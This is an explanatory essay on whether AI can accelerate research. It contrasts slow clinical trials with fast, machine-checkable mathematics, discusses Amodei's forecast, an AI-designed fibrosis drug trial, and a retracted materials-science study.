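AI companies can at least buy more chips, but doctors testing a drug often have to wait to see how the disease develops. New drugs usually go through three rounds of trials in people, each of which depends on the results of the one before. The first is small and checks mainly for safety, the second looks for a suitable dose and signs of benefit, and the third compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in many patients.

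Medical research has to wait partly because of biology. With more patients, doctors can detect a benefit in the first year more reliably, but they still have to wait five years to find side effects that appear in the fifth. The rest of the delay comes from the evidence regulators and hospitals demand and the time they take to approve a trial, recruit patients and review the results. Even if a machine could write the application in minutes, the trial would still have to wait for the committee to meet.

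Better drugs would shorten some of this wait. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect. A trial that needs 1,600 patients to detect a modest benefit would need only about 400 to detect one twice as large. At 50 new patients a month, recruitment would take 8 months instead of 32.

The rate of discovery can also be high despite a long delay. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test. Instant discovery would cut the total only from twelve years to eight. But if machines found ten times as many good drugs, and hospitals could test them all at once, ten times as many would reach patients every year after the first eight. The delay does the most harm when the next idea depends on the trial's result, as it may when nobody understands what causes a disease.

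### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

*Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei's well-known forecast of what AI could do for medicine, draws a similar distinction between delay and the rate of discovery. Amodei rejects the view that a superior intelligence would solve every problem almost at once, because building things and running experiments takes time. He finds it equally implausible that data and social obstacles already limit progress so tightly that more intelligence would add very little, because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very able people would solve much faster.

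Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, and hiring more pilots helps little when there are no planes to fly, so economists would say the marginal return to pilots is low. Amodei proposes asking how much a little more intelligence adds, and what runs short once intelligence is plentiful. His list includes the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Benjamin Jones has since turned "marginal returns to intelligence" into a quantity that economists can calculate for each field.

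Amodei still expects AI to make discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, bringing 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. One reason is that the machine he has in mind would do everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing people to carry them out. He also thinks that a few tools and techniques account for much of biology's progress, and that people could have found some of them much sooner. Scientists knew of CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, from the 1980s, but took about 25 more years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He argues, too, that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Regulators cleared the first COVID-19 vaccines in about nine months, when the benefit was large and the need urgent.

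He expects intelligence to overcome some of the obstacles over time, for example by using cells in a dish to learn what once required live animals. But he is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year. Researchers have to repeat some experiments a certain number of times in sequence, and too many things would have to go right at the first attempt to finish within a year. Trammell expressed a similar view almost two years later.

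CRISPR is good evidence that important observations can be overlooked. It is weaker evidence of how much a machine would speed up research, because the overlooked observations people remember are the ones that turned out to matter. In the 1980s, a machine would have had to pick the CRISPR observation out from thousands of other oddities that led nowhere.

Rising difficulty also makes the forecast harder to meet. With β at 3.1, the figure for the whole economy, if research effort jumped tenfold and then kept growing at its old rate, it would produce about 29 years' worth of ordinary progress in five years and 45 in ten. That is slightly below the bottom of Amodei's range, even with no waiting. To reach 100 years in ten, research effort would have to rise much more than tenfold, or progress in biology would have to get harder more slowly than in the economy as a whole. Either could happen,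 but Amodei's figure is an informed guess by the head of an AI company rather than an estimate.

### Mathematics, where checking is cheap

Mathematicians don't have to wait for cells or patients, and they can write a proof in a language such as Lean, which lets a computer check every step. AI has made its fastest progress in mathematics, as we would expect if waiting is what holds research back.

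In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, the model had found solutions that other people had already published. Searching the literature is useful, but the claim was false even if the solutions were correct. A program that checks proofs cannot tell whether a result is new.

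Results on unsolved problems followed within months. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI models tackle ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) warned that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a conjecture by Erdős about points on a flat surface. He had guessed that the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart would grow only slightly faster than the number of points.

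OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in the summer. Each result solved a long-standing problem or made substantial progress on one. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 in computing at its public prices. People then used the same model to turn the arguments into papers, and the model translated them into a form that a computer could check. The $2,000 is remarkably little for ten such results, but it excludes the cost of the problems the model failed to solve.

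A Lean proof gives very strong assurance that the argument is sound, provided the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. Other proofs need human readers. If a specialist needed two weeks for each, checking a hundred would take nearly four years of one person's work, so checking could become the slow step if results arrived by the hundred. Unlike the years of a clinical trial, though, this reading can be divided among mathematicians, and machines may well take over much of it by writing more of the proofs in Lean.

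It is harder to say how much the results are worth. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests they could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. That is possible, but it will take other research. Someone also has to decide which problems deserve attention. Willison (2026) quotes a profile of the mathematician Terence Tao, who expects large collaborations in which people keep the creative parts and machines do most of the technical work. This describes the present division of labour but is less convincing as a prediction, since finding a disproof that had escaped people for 80 years surely takes some creativity.

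### Biology, where somebody has to run the test

A computer can check a proof, but only a trial in patients can show whether a drug works. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the target for rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, and to design the molecule. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. In *Nature Medicine*, Xu and colleagues (2025) reported a trial with 71 patients. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less.

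This is encouraging, but each group had fewer than 20 patients and the margins of error overlap. The trial's main purpose was to check safety. Twelve weeks is too short to learn whether the drug helps people live longer, and only a larger and longer trial can answer that. AI may have produced a good idea much sooner than chemists would have, but doctors still have to follow patients long enough to see whether the drug changes the course of their disease.

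### Whose judgement counts in AI research

AI research falls between mathematics and medicine. Many experiments take hours instead of years, but no program can certify that a finding is interesting or that the experiment behind it was a fair test. *Does AI speed up research?* argues that AI lacks the taste to find groundbreaking ideas, because agents can make the easy improvements but cannot keep building on them. The evidence dates from March 2026 and may understate what newer models can do. But even a model that chooses the next step better than a person most of the time, as one did in Anthropic's test, could miss the ideas that would take research in a new direction.

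Human judgement also takes time. If a person has to approve every result, the research can go no faster than that person can read. One professor told Field and colleagues that once machines could run complete research cycles, people would become the bottleneck and companies would try to remove them. That would save time, but it could let through weak work that an expert would have rejected.

Judgement can fail among people as well. Toner-Rodgers (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, claimed to follow more than 1,000 scientists at a large company as they started using an AI tool to design materials. The scientists supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Economists and journalists cited the paper widely because it seemed to trace AI's benefit from idea to product. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology,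 where Toner-Rodgers had been a doctoral student, announced that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the research.

The paper is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that AI speeds up materials discovery. Partly because outsiders could not inspect the company's records, its figures circulated for about six months before MIT disowned them. In materials science, someone has to make and measure the material, and readers have to trust that they did, whereas a false proof in Lean fails as soon as someone runs the checker.
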